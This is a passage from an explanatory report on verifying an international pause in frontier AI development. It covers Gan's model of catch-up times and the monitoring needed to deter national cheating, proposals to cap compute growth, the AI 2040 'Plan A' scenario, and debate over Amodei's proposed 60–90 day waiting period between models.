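The ratio *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. As the follower gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader, so it slows down. For example, with *u* = 3.9 and δ = 13.2% a month, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

AI conversion time assumes a fully prepared developer taking the fastest plausible route to a prohibited model, while catch-up time measures how long a country that starts behind a rival would take to match it at its expected speed. Once the follower catches up, its best model is only as capable as one the leader already has. A leader that has stopped just below a prohibited level might be able to cross it in days.

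Catch-up time can play the same role as conversion time in the buffer condition, though. If the leader wants to restart its programme before the follower overtakes it, *D* + *R* must be less than the catch-up time. An agreement that bans specific models and also has to preserve a balance between rivals would need to meet the condition for both times, and the conversion time is usually the stricter one.

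### Why the time shrinks during a pause

In Gan's example, both countries keep buying chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the follower's research capacity doubles every 12 months. The capability gap stays the same as long as both sides comply, but the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it can close the gap.

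After a year, *r* has doubled, so *u* falls from 3.9 to about 2, and the catch-up time from the simple formula falls from 12 months to about 8. After two years, *u* is about 1 and the catch-up time is about 5 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

A fixed detection goal can therefore become too slow over time. Suppose inspectors aim to find any secret programme within a year of its start, which is just about adequate at first. If the follower begins to cheat in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their goal, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

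### How much monitoring makes cheating unattractive

Gan then asks how much monitoring would persuade each country to comply. In the model, inspectors uncover a secret programme at a random time, with an average of *m* findings per month while a country is cheating. If other countries have *w* months in which a finding is still useful, the chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*).

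Each outcome has a value for the country choosing whether to cheat. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, its rival restarts development and the two countries are back in a race. Cheating does not pay if its average value is no more than that of restraint:

e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

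This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

ξ measures how tempting it is to break out. Halving the time available doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by an amount Gan sets at 27 times *m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Cooperation is possible only if ξ/*w* is below that limit, so *w* must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. In the example, countries can respond at once, so *w* is the catch-up time, which falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the pause.

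| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Findings a month to deter cheating | Findings a month for 90% detection | Value of the agreement after paying to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.19 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 0.27 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

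An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would do better to abandon the agreement than to pay for enough monitoring.

### Detection at 32% and at 90%

At the start of the pause, the monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of finding it in time (1 − e^(−0.383)), which is between the IAEA's low (20%) and medium (50%) detection probabilities. The average wait for a finding is about 31 months. The 32% chance is enough in the example because a cheater loses much more if caught than it gains if it succeeds.

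A 90% chance of detection, which the IAEA counts as high, would require *m* = ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 findings a month. That is more than three times the 0.056 that the two countries would pay for. For them to afford the higher rate even at the start, the price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70%.

The right standard depends on the agreement's purpose. Deterrence by the risk of early detection is one of the aims in paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, and a 32% risk may be enough to deter a government that weighs its options as the model assumes. But if that government cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. A party that thinks one prohibited AI model could cause an irreversible disaster would reasonably want the higher figure.

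Deterrence also requires a believable threat. In the example, the leader would restart the race after discovering cheating, because its payoff is 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it continues to wait. This assumes that a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan also tried 80%, a figure from the scenario that supplied other inputs for the model. At that level, the leader would rather let the follower win than join a race that would probably end in disaster. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

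All these numbers are illustrative. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the price of monitoring, and took the lead and the initial catch-up time from a scenario. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement at the original price would never work.

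The model also assumes that every finding is true. At Tokai, inspectors and operators took years to establish innocent explanations for missing plutonium. An AI inspectorate that often raised false alarms could restart a race by mistake. The model further assumes that overtaking a rival is valuable in itself, even briefly. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first once the three-year pause ends. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the general result that a fixed gap in capability gives less protection as compute grows.

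### Goals that tighten by date

One remedy is to write a schedule of shrinking detection times into the agreement, so that nobody has to negotiate a stricter goal later. If governments need two months to respond, inspectors in Gan's example would have 10 months to find a violation at the start of the pause, 6.6 months after a year and 3.7 months after two years. The IAEA's experience suggests that setting the schedule in advance matters, since the agency has kept most of its timeliness goals for 40 years, partly because stricter ones would cost more.

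The parties would also have to agree on a growing budget, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over the first two years of the example. AI conversion time could shrink even faster. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress brings a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, a detection goal of 30 days would have to fall to three days within 12 months.

Gan also suggests a shorter agreement with an earlier scheduled restart, so that the pause ends before the catch-up time becomes too short. Countries could then negotiate a new agreement that reflects the chips and methods available by then.

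Gan also considers making the agreement more valuable by having both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause and let inspectors verify it. This makes restraint safer and cheating less tempting, and in the example it extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### Caps on compute growth

Growing compute causes the problem in Gan's model, so limiting it would slow the decline directly. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would fail in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

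The same reasoning gives a rough cap on compute growth for a longer agreement. By month 18.9, compute in the example has grown about ninefold (2^(18.9/6)). For a pause to last five years, that growth would have to take 60 months, so compute could double only about once every 19 months. If it doubled once a year, cooperation would last about 38 months.

A cap on growth is easier to verify than a limit on research because inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. But when a cap keeps declared stocks small, a given hidden stock is a larger share of the total and gives a cheater a bigger advantage. A cap also doesn't stop algorithms from improving.

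### Plan A and its critics

Plan A, from *AI 2040*, would put several of these measures into practice. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in July 2026 and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both sides declare their compute, let inspectors count chips and make their research transparent.

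According to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed one of the scenario's authors, nations in Plan A also cap growth at one doubling a year by trading a limited supply of compute permits. If researchers still cannot make AI reliably safe, the pause can continue indefinitely.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. This does not show that Plan A would fail, because Plan A would slow the growth of compute and the pause in Gan's example starts at an earlier stage of AI. But Plan A's supporters would need to explain how monitoring could keep up for five years or longer.

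In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that controls on large data centres are not enough, because if researchers can still publish freely, someone may find an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model runs on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict the spread of technical knowledge, with penalties like those for leaking military secrets. The concern is that a published algorithm would shorten the conversion time *C* for everyone at once.

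A defender of the plan replied that it includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments secretly knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run dangerous models without the other noticing. Secrecy would keep the algorithm away from small groups but would not solve the problem of verification between the governments.

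Another critic wanted to rely mainly on restricting the supply of compute. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The critic thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. The approach fits the evidence that many algorithmic gains depend on scale, and it would be easier to inspect than a research ban. However, it would leave far less compute for the lawful uses that Plan A tries to keep.

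### A lower warning level and a prepared response

A lower warning level gives inspectors an earlier start, though it helps little against a developer with 100,000 chips. For a developer with 10,000 chips, lowering the level from a tenth to a hundredth of the prohibited compute gives inspectors 26 more days on a run towards 10^26 FLOP.

In Shavit's scheme, looking for runs a tenth as large takes about ten times as many samples, so the developer with 100,000 chips would have about 7,700 of them checked each year instead of 770. Inspectors would also have to examine many more lawful runs.

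Shortening the response may be more practical. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between a finding and the response moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 454 days after finding the country in non-compliance. Even with immediate detection, a response that slow would take longer than the catch-up time on the first day of the pause.

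Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, UN sanctions could return within 30 days of a complaint, and no country could veto their return. A similar rule would be fast enough for a catch-up time of several months, but too slow for an AI conversion time of two weeks. For the fastest routes, the first response would have to come before anyone had proved a violation. An agreement could require a developer who cannot explain a suspicious record within a day to stop the run, and allow the run to resume once inspectors are satisfied. A mistaken stop would waste some chip time but would be easy to reverse, unlike sanctions or a renewed race.

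Somebody would still need the authority to order the stop. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's training as well as its release if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary decisions. The two aims conflict when there are only days to act, unless the process allows a temporary stop before a full review.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days between models

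Amodei has also proposed a way to slow development within one country. In September 2026 he argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His November essay, as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes a mandatory "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time the company could not use the model to improve future ones. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

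The wait would give inspectors a fixed period to test each model before it speeds up further research. But 60 to 90 days may well be too short, because METR's published review of the models Anthropic had in July 2026 came out 113 days after the date it covered.

Verifying the waiting period requires knowing when it began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer file a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights, with an auditor. The wait would start on the filing date. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90 as models become more capable and their faults harder to find. The developer could keep training the same model during the wait. annawang argues that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

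That exception limits how much the wait can help the buffer, because the wait slows only one of the main routes to a prohibited model, research sped up by AI. It would not lengthen the AI conversion time for further training, reinforcement learning or better tools.

Critics also doubt that the wait would delay much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied a 60-day wait to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and it delayed superintelligence by about four months. Research continued during the wait with the best AI system already in use, which was only slightly weaker. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. Both estimates come from the same family of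 models, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

Anthropic has begun with less, a promise to wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model for research on more capable ones. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days if all companies did the same. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company also delayed a training run. Lifland estimates that this delay lasted six weeks but postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continued. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait far too short and wants companies to stop altogether. He assumes six more generations of Claude models, over which the waits would add up to 84 days.

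Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down. Lifland supports Amodei's wait as a first step but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. In Gan's example, a leader that stops alone is overtaken after 12 months. Amodei's wait of two to five months is shorter than that, so one country could adopt it even if its rivals did not. The slowdown of many years that Lifland wants would outlast the leader's margin and need the verification that Shavit and Gan describe.
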